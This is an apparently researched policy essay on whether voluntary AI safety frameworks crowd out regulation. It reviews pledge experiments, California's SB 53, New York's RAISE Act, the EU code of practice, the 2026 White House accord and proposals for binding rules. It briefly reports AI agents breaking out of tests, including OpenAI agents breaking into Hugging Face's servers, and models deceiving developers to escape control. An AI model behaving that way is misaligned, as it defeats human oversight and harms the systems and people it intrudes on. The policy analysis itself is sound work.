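The model assumes that the voluntary step is binding, as when a firm installs cleaner equipment, and that citizens can see what it is worth. Suppose firms promise a step worth 7 and deliver only 3. Citizens who gave up their campaign are 4 worse off than if they had fought. They can start again when they find out, but they still have to pay for the campaign, and they have gone without the law in the meantime.

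Citizens can also overestimate the value of a promise that firms keep. If they think a step is worth 7 when it is worth only 2, it ends the campaign just as well as a step really worth 7 would, but leaves them 5 worse off. The weaker step probably also costs firms less, so they have a reason to offer it.

AI frameworks fit these assumptions badly. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Zhu found that developers left many changes to their frameworks unexplained, and outsiders can verify little of what the companies do. Maxwell and colleagues note that a non-binding step would have no strategic effect in their model because citizens would see through it, but real citizens may not.

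Voluntary practice can also make a law easier to win, which the model leaves out. If frameworks show lawmakers which safeguards are workable, and this reduces the cost of the campaign from 3 to 1, campaigning for the law is worth 9, and a voluntary step worth 7 no longer stops it. Frameworks can therefore both discourage campaigns for a law and make them easier to win, and only evidence can show which effect is larger.

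### Experiments on environmental pledges

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for strict regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about such programmes and varied how many firms in an industry had joined. Among 1,708 members of the public, support for strict regulation started at 50. A follow-up with officials tested the effect of nearly all firms in an industry taking part.

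| Who answered | Firms in the programme | Fall in support for strict regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Half | 2 to 3 points |
| Public | All | 10 to 11 points |
| Officials | 95% | 8 points |
| Officials | All | 13 points |

When every firm joined, the programme reduced public support for strict rules by about a fifth. The share of firms that joined mattered far more than the programme's content, since weak programmes reduced support as much as strong ones. Participants in the study thus made the misjudgement described above, giving up a strict law as readily for a small step as for a large one. Among officials, 5 of the 13 points of lost support came from the last 5% of firms joining, perhaps because officials see even one holdout as a sign that an industry still needs a law.

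Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) later found much smaller effects. Their paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies' publicity. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but no better at persuading people to support or oppose a law.

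The second experiment was about Walmart and neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose the subject because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Support for regulation rose slightly, by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

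Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information. This casts serious doubt on the earlier finding for the general public, but does not affect the result for officials.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that a company's announcement about a practice could instead increase support for a law requiring it. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on individual firms' commitments, describe a moderate increase that was strongest among conservatives. A conservative who distrusts regulation may find it more reasonable once a large company has shown that it can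 operate under such a rule.

The studies may have reached different results because they asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the company had already done, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. A pledge might well make people more willing to make its terms law but less interested in stricter rules. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differed in the number of firms involved.

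A Swiss experiment complicates the finding that weak programmes work as well as strong ones. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports on 1,564 people around the time of a national referendum on companies' conduct in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. The public campaign on the subject may have made the Swiss better at judging companies' promises.

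Learning that a promise was hollow may not quickly restore lost support for regulation. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,112 people in which policy preferences changed only modestly, even when attitudes shifted.

Private action did not displace political action in another experiment, held shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. According to *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), people who could invest in a climate-friendly fund were no less willing to donate to the cause or vote for the law. A British replication gave similar results. Investing one's own money differs from hearing about a company's pledge, but the study has the advantage of measuring donations as well as opinions.

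### How far does this carry over to AI?

All of these experiments are about the environment or business conduct abroad, and the researchers told participants about the pledge. Few people know that AI safety frameworks exist, so even a large effect on those who do would barely change overall public opinion. Support for AI regulation has also stayed high through three years of pledges.

Greater trust in AI companies might not reduce support for regulation much either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. When asked to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals, people overall preferred government authority to company self-regulation, but only by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for safety over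 innovation. The preference for government was clear in the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation.

The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so they are weak evidence about rules for catastrophic risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the association between trust in the industry and support for regulation depended on whether the statistical model also included perceived risk.

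In AI, voluntary pledges are more likely to forestall regulation through their effect on officials. Officials know about the pledges, having arranged several of them, and their support for regulation fell the most in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment. But AI companies have never fully participated. Several that signed the Seoul pledge missed its deadline, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. If holdouts matter as much in AI as they did in the experiment, the pledges should have done little to reassure officials. However, a government that counts only its own country's leading companies might see participation as much closer to complete.

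### Officials who preferred promises

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating general-purpose AI models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The proposal was an explicit attempt to substitute self-regulation for binding rules. It failed, and the final Act imposes duties on the developers of these models, with fines for violations.

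Canada's government introduced a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap while Parliament considered an AI bill. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the code remained in place. There is no good reason to think the bill would have passed without the code, although the order of events might suggest it. The bill lapsed along with many others in a political crisis, and critics had attacked its drafting from the start.

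The United States is the clearest recent case. In September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Duball concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But Trump already opposed AI regulation before the accord. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

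An official who does not want a law can cite a pledge without having been persuaded by it. Evidence that the pledge made the difference would have to show an official who favoured a law, changed position when the companies made their promise, and gave the promise as the reason. None of these three cases includes such an official.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) attributes the veto to the burden on developers, so Newsom was not deferring to the companies' promises.

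Newsom then convened a group of experts and on 29 September 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), their other main duties are to publish a transparency report on each new model, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report critical safety incidents, and respect new whistleblower protections.

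The table compares what METR found in companies' frameworks with what the laws now require. California and New York share a column because New York's law closely follows California's.

| Element of a framework | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Developer must set and explain its own | Developer must define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable |
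| Deployment safeguards | Must describe and apply its own | Must reduce risk to an acceptable level |
| Security for model weights | Must describe and apply its own | Must aim to stop non-state attackers and insiders |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Must review risks when deciding on release, with no duty to stop | May release only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | None | May continue only if it judges the risk acceptable |
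| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Not specified | Required |
| Timetable for testing | Left to the developer | Checks during development and after release |
| Accountability | Must describe internal governance | Must assign responsibility for each risk |
| Procedure for updates | Must publish material changes and the reasons for them | Must send updates to the EU's AI Office |

The American states mostly made compulsory what companies were already doing. They require the four elements that nearly every framework contained, but not thorough testing or conditions for halting development, the two that companies most often omitted.

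California's law goes further than common practice in some respects. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish and justify the change within 30 days, a rule aimed at the kind of silent revision that Zhu found. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it gives staff more protection from retaliation than most companies had promised before 2026.

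Skadden points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, which is the law's largest omission. A developer that follows a weak framework and contributes to a disaster would have complied with the law, though someone could still sue it for negligence. SB 53 also requires a developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to hire any.

Newsom's office wrote in its announcement that the law "builds public trust" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2025). The companies had said the same about the frameworks that the law now requires.

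### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was softened in the same way in a single year. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

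New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

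New York kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write more rules and will have an office to administer the law. This rulemaking power may matter more than the law's initial text, because the department can tighten its rules as the science improves without going back to the legislature. Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

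Twice, then, a bill that would have required companies to hold back dangerous models gave way to one that required them to publish and follow frameworks. This could be because voluntary practice makes people more willing to codify it and less willing to go beyond it. It could also be because the governors feared driving AI companies away and wanted the mildest law they could defend. In that case the frameworks still mattered, because they offered a respectable alternative to the strict bill. Without them, the governors might have signed a stricter bill or none.

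### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law and requires more of their developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model (including adversarially), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that run it.

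The Act does not specify in detail how to do this. Independent experts, with contributions from companies, drafted a code of practice that sets out the steps, and published it in July 2025. Under the code, each developer writes a safety and security framework much like the ones companies were already writing. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

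The code comes closest to codifying the promise to stop. Signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They still choose the criteria for "acceptable", which is the same weakness as in the Seoul pledge, but they now have to defend their choice to a regulator. The code also requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

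The EU's approach gives the public and outside researchers less information than California's does. Developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. EU officials may still learn more about a model than anyone in California will.

### Penalties and enforcement

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to the law firm Steptoe, violations might include failing to publish a framework, make required disclosures or report an incident. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market.

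For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $300 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour of that company's sales ($10 billion ÷ 8,760 hours is about $1.14 million). If keeping a promise means delaying a model by a month, the fine alone will not change the company's decision. An official finding that the company broke its own safety rules could influence it more, because customers, investors and courts might react.

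Enforcement has had little time to develop. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

One difficulty with a law that makes a company follow its own framework is that the framework's vague passages become legal questions, and the company has an interest in the looser reading. In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with "high" cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

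The breach of Hugging Face suggests another gap. Most of California's categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but not in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test and hurt nobody, so it is unclear whether the law required a report.

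### What the companies lobbied for

Publishing a framework did not make a company support a law. OpenAI and Google both had frameworks by the summer of 2024, but both opposed SB 1047, as did Meta. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Anthropic asked for major changes, including the removal of penalties before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made some of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had no framework yet, supported the bill.

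SB 53 drew less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did and stop them from quietly dropping those practices under competitive pressure. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU code, or a testing agreement with the federal government, in place of separate state rules. Meta mildly supported the bill, while several industry associations remained opposed.

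When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

European lawmakers faced similar pressure while drafting the AI Act. OpenAI lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk category, and the French developer Mistral argued against strict rules for such models. When the code of practice came out, Meta refused to sign, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for a voluntary framework, but by signing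 the code it accepted a similar duty overseen by a regulator.

A company may have commercial reasons to support putting voluntary commitments into law. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that some firms adopt costly standards in the hope of triggering a law that raises their rivals' costs. SB 53 cost Anthropic little, since it already did most of what the law requires, but cost more for a competitor starting from nothing. Self-interest can still produce a good law, but it gives a company no reason to support rules stricter than its own practice. Dana and Nadler also cite work showing that regulators may demand more from firms that have revealed how much they can do, which could lead a cautious company not to disclose its best safeguards.

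SB 53 gives voluntary promises little protection. Less than eight weeks after it took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its promise to pause. The law required only that Anthropic publish the new version and give its reasons, and Anthropic did both.

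## When should voluntary practice give way to binding rules?

On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies and President Trump signed a safety pledge at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the copy Trump posted online is titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Congress has not agreed on a law for frontier models, so the pledge is the main federal response to their risks. It is also a current test of how much voluntary practice can do.

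### The September accord

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that a frontier developer should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems;
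- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four sets a capability threshold or commits a company to hold a model back. The accord carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The six companies already followed several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so signing required little change.

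*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. No Chinese or European developer is a party to it.

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed on one with the government's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

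| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

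The dates are an improvement, because many companies published frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline. Outsiders will know within weeks whether each company has named an auditor. But a company can meet the deadline for naming one by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. They only "will aim to" hold the board meeting on time, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

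In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord gives the task force no penalty for companies that ignore the warning.

The signatories also wrote that companies should develop AI in a way that builds public trust. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed nine days before the signing, worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Repeating that question after the auditors have reported would test the accord more fairly than asking people whether they approve of it.

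### The case for staying voluntary

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. In its article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but noted that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for keeping standards voluntary is that AI changes before laws governing it can take effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House AI task force. If Congress had turned that report into law, companies might now be spending money on the wrong safeguards. A voluntary standard is easier to correct because six companies can rewrite it at a meeting.

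The Trump administration adds that slowing down would help China. It also relies on existing law, and Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI for harm. Wildeford, who does not oppose regulation, gives an example of an old law working on a new problem. Federal regulators used a 1991 law on automated calls to fine a political consultant $6 million for using a fake of President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters.

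Regulators could punish the harm in that example afterwards, but a fine would be an inadequate response to an engineered pandemic. The agencies Trump listed also pursue people who misuse models, whereas a frontier developer's main failing might be carelessness. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive business practice.

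The case for keeping practice voluntary while knowledge is changing also depends on somebody learning from it. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations complains that the White House has disclosed so little about its reviews that companies, Congress and the public struggle to judge their rigor. If the results stay secret, the people who would have to design a better rule will not learn from them, though a few officials may learn a good deal.

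### Voluntary practice as a trial for law

Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a stage in making law. A company writes its own policy, then companies and governments agree on broader pledges. Practices that prove workable become customary across the industry, and lawmakers make them compulsory if too few companies follow them or if they turn out to be too weak. Trying practices out before requiring them protects against harmful rules. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Reviews of new projects under this American law can take four or five years and have delayed the clean energy it should have helped.

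The accord's signatories accept part of this reasoning, acknowledging that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But a trial needs a criterion for failure, and neither the accord nor the December timetable states what result would lead to legislation. Without one, supporters can treat success as proof that no law is necessary and ask for more time if the measures fail.

Wildeford acknowledges that the method has limits. Industries usually learn from accidents. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911 led to the state's first dam safety law. But a large enough AI disaster might leave no one alive to pass a law afterward. AI may also advance too fast for a sequence that took decades in aviation. Wildeford therefore concludes that governments may have to act earlier than they normally would and accept some bad trade-offs. He wrote this in February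 2025, before AI agents broke out of their tests at several companies.

### A self-regulatory organisation

Some proposals try to combine the industry's expertise with compulsion through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under powers that a government grants and supervises. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which inspects stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of that business.

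Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar American-led body for AI in July 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed an organisation that would test advanced models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to authorise one and put the Commerce Department in charge, working with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The body would organise, fund and certify evaluators, set rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards.

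Such a body could change its tests in weeks, which Congress cannot do, and could pay enough to hire people who understand the models. A statute could also settle whether antitrust law allows rivals to agree to delay their products. The proposal includes two of the things that seem to have helped in nuclear power: competent inspectors and a regulator that can act if they fail.

The value of a testing body set up by AI companies depends on its legal backing. If Congress does nothing, a developer that dislikes the body's findings can leave, and the body becomes another voluntary group with no power to penalize developers.

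Funding is another difficulty. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body might have fewer than ten large members, and losing one could cut its budget by a tenth or more. A compulsory fee, which companies would owe whatever the body found, would reduce the pressure to avoid offending them.

The body would also have little power over Chinese developers that release downloadable models. The Council on Foreign Relations says many American organisations are exploring using these models for important decisions. The body could still set rules for American companies that host or sell them.

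### The case for legislating now

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation is not enough to make sure AI companies take decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says that developers compete for the gains from moving fast, while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong. He wants strong legal liability and regulation to change these incentives.

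Anthropic's position has moved towards theirs. In June 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, said safety advocates had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws because they "felt like all that was possible". He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had made the risks undeniable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added that government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

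On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five parts:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- embedded evaluators would work inside the companies;
- a company with a much stronger model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one;
- government could block training that it judged too risky.

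The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and nobody can keep up. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Microsoft had not signed the accord, but it evidently does not oppose oversight. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on the practices that companies have already developed while keeping authority over the requirements. This is close to Wildeford's sequence, except that Microsoft thinks the trial has already run long enough.

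The prospects for binding rules in Congress are uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. However, Trump could veto a bill, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's ideas have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

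### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. This usually works through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. The large company might welcome such a law even if the law did nothing for safety.

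Some people outside the administration also distrust Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. He objects to letting the leading company decide how the industry should be governed.

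One reply to Sacks is that a law can exempt small companies from its heaviest duties, as California's does, so the start-up in the example would not face them. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also most hurt the company with the strongest model, because competitors could use the time to catch up. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for that. However, Anthropic already employs embedded evaluators, so requiring them would burden it less than its rivals. Sacks's charge could therefore be right about the evaluators even if it is wrong about the waiting period.

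A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices raised the opposite worry. Politico published it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

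Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators and that OpenAI supports. Hashim thought the draft could forestall stronger rules and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objected that an opening offer shows Congress what a company would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would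 revise the text.

A leading company can capture regulation by making the rules too demanding for newcomers or too weak to constrain itself. Its motives are hard to establish in either case, so lawmakers can more usefully ask who would bear the burden of each clause, and whether the clause would still make sense if the company had not proposed it.

### Federal pre-emption

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. This is federal pre-emption, in which a national law or policy displaces state laws on the same subject. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws has the same aim, but an executive order normally cannot cancel a state law by itself, so an act of Congress is the larger threat to the states.

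Supporters of federal pre-emption reasonably object to letting each state set its own rules. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so one legislature can in effect set rules for the whole country. New York and California have already set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. Developers can manage two such laws, but if there were twenty, safety staff could end up filling in forms instead of examining models. National security agencies also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that state offices do not.

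The main objection to Congress overriding state AI laws is what would replace them. California has the only American law in force that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January. If Congress removed these laws and left companies with the September accord, following those frameworks would become voluntary again.

Congress could avoid this by setting minimum requirements that states may exceed. Companies that want uniform rules will prefer a federal law that bars states from going further. That can be a fair exchange if the federal law is at least as strict as the strictest state law on every subject where it displaces state law, and if some agency enforces it. Congress could also leave the state laws standing until the federal duties are in force, so that a federal delay does not create a period when neither applies.

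### Five questions

The positions differ more on what conditions must be met before rules become binding than on whether they ever should. Based on these arguments, policymakers could ask five questions about any voluntary practice before making it compulsory.

1. Is the practice mature enough to write down? Lawmakers can copy something that companies already do, but they have to guess at something nobody has tried.
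2. Can outsiders check it? A legal duty that nobody can verify mainly burdens honest companies.
3. Do holdouts undo it? If one company's refusal makes everyone else's effort pointless, voluntary practice will not be enough.
4. Is the harm severe or irreversible? Society can afford to learn from small accidents.
5. Would a rule freeze bad methods? A law that names a particular test may keep companies running it long after better ones exist.

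Lawmakers can use the questions about holdouts and severity to judge whether there is reason to legislate, and those about maturity, checking and bad methods to judge whether they can write a good rule yet, and what kind.

Severity and the risk of bad methods often pull in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how to weigh them. Let *h* be the amount by which a rule would cut the yearly chance of a disaster, *D* the damage the disaster would do, and *W* the total waste from adopting an imperfect rule now instead of a better one in a year. Legislating now is better when

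*h* × *D* > *W*.

Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by half a percentage point. Waiting a year then costs 0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion on average. If the early rule wastes $1 billion a year and Congress takes five years to correct it, *W* is $5 billion and waiting is better. If an agency can correct it after one year, *W* falls to $1 billion and legislating now is better. Because the speed of correction alone can change which choice is better, the power to revise a rule may matter as much as its first draft.

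Nobody knows the value of *h* for any AI rule, and nobody can sensibly put a number on the harm from a disaster that ended human control of AI. The calculation is still a useful check on both sides, because each tends to consider only the harm from the mistake it fears.

### Three practices compared

Publishing a framework, getting an outside evaluation before release, and pausing at a capability threshold come out differently.

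| Question | Publishing a framework | Outside evaluation before release | Pausing at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can outsiders check it? | Easily | Its existence, but less easily its quality | Only with people inside the company |
| Do holdouts undo it? | Mostly not | In part | Almost entirely |
| Severe or irreversible harm? | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, more than the others |
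| Would a rule freeze bad methods? | Not if companies choose the contents | Yes, if it names the tests | Yes, if it fixes the threshold |
| What follows | Require it now | Require access now and keep the tests adjustable | Create a supervised power to stop, without a fixed trigger |

The law should now require AI developers to publish their risk frameworks. Companies have done so since 2023, anyone can check whether a framework has been published, and one company's framework is still useful if another refuses to publish. The requirement would be a small burden, so even a modest benefit would justify it. California, New York and the European Union have already reached this conclusion in different ways. Congress should add a federal requirement, or at least leave the state ones in place. The requirement should also cover revisions, many of which developers have left unexplained.

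A company can meet a publication requirement with a lax framework. Lawmakers could demand more precise contents, but the more they specify, the more they risk locking today's methods into law. A reasonable middle course is to require each company to state its thresholds and the evidence that would show it had crossed them, but let the company choose both.

Outside evaluation is harder because evaluators have worked inside Anthropic only since October and still lack agreed standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in OpenAI's blueprint for governing frontier AI. The most important duties it lists, including evaluations of severe risk and comparable reports, depend on unstated prerequisites. For example, a government cannot compare two companies' results until someone has settled how to measure them.

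That is a reason to divide the duty rather than postpone all of it. A law could already require the largest developers to give qualified evaluators access before release, with enough time and information, and to let them report serious findings to a public agency. These requirements don't depend on knowing the best test for biological risk. The agency, or a self-regulatory organisation under its supervision, could choose the tests and replace them as the science improves. The law should also require companies to respond to the findings. Miranda Bogen warned in Rubio-Licht's report that without such arrangements evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise", and the study of certified chemical plants lends her warning some support.

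The case for a binding rule is stronger when some developers don't follow the voluntary practice. A developer that skips the evaluation can release its model weeks before a careful competitor, and even a small lead may be valuable when competition is close. Requiring the evaluation of every U.S. developer removes that advantage among them, but not for a foreign developer whose model Americans can download.

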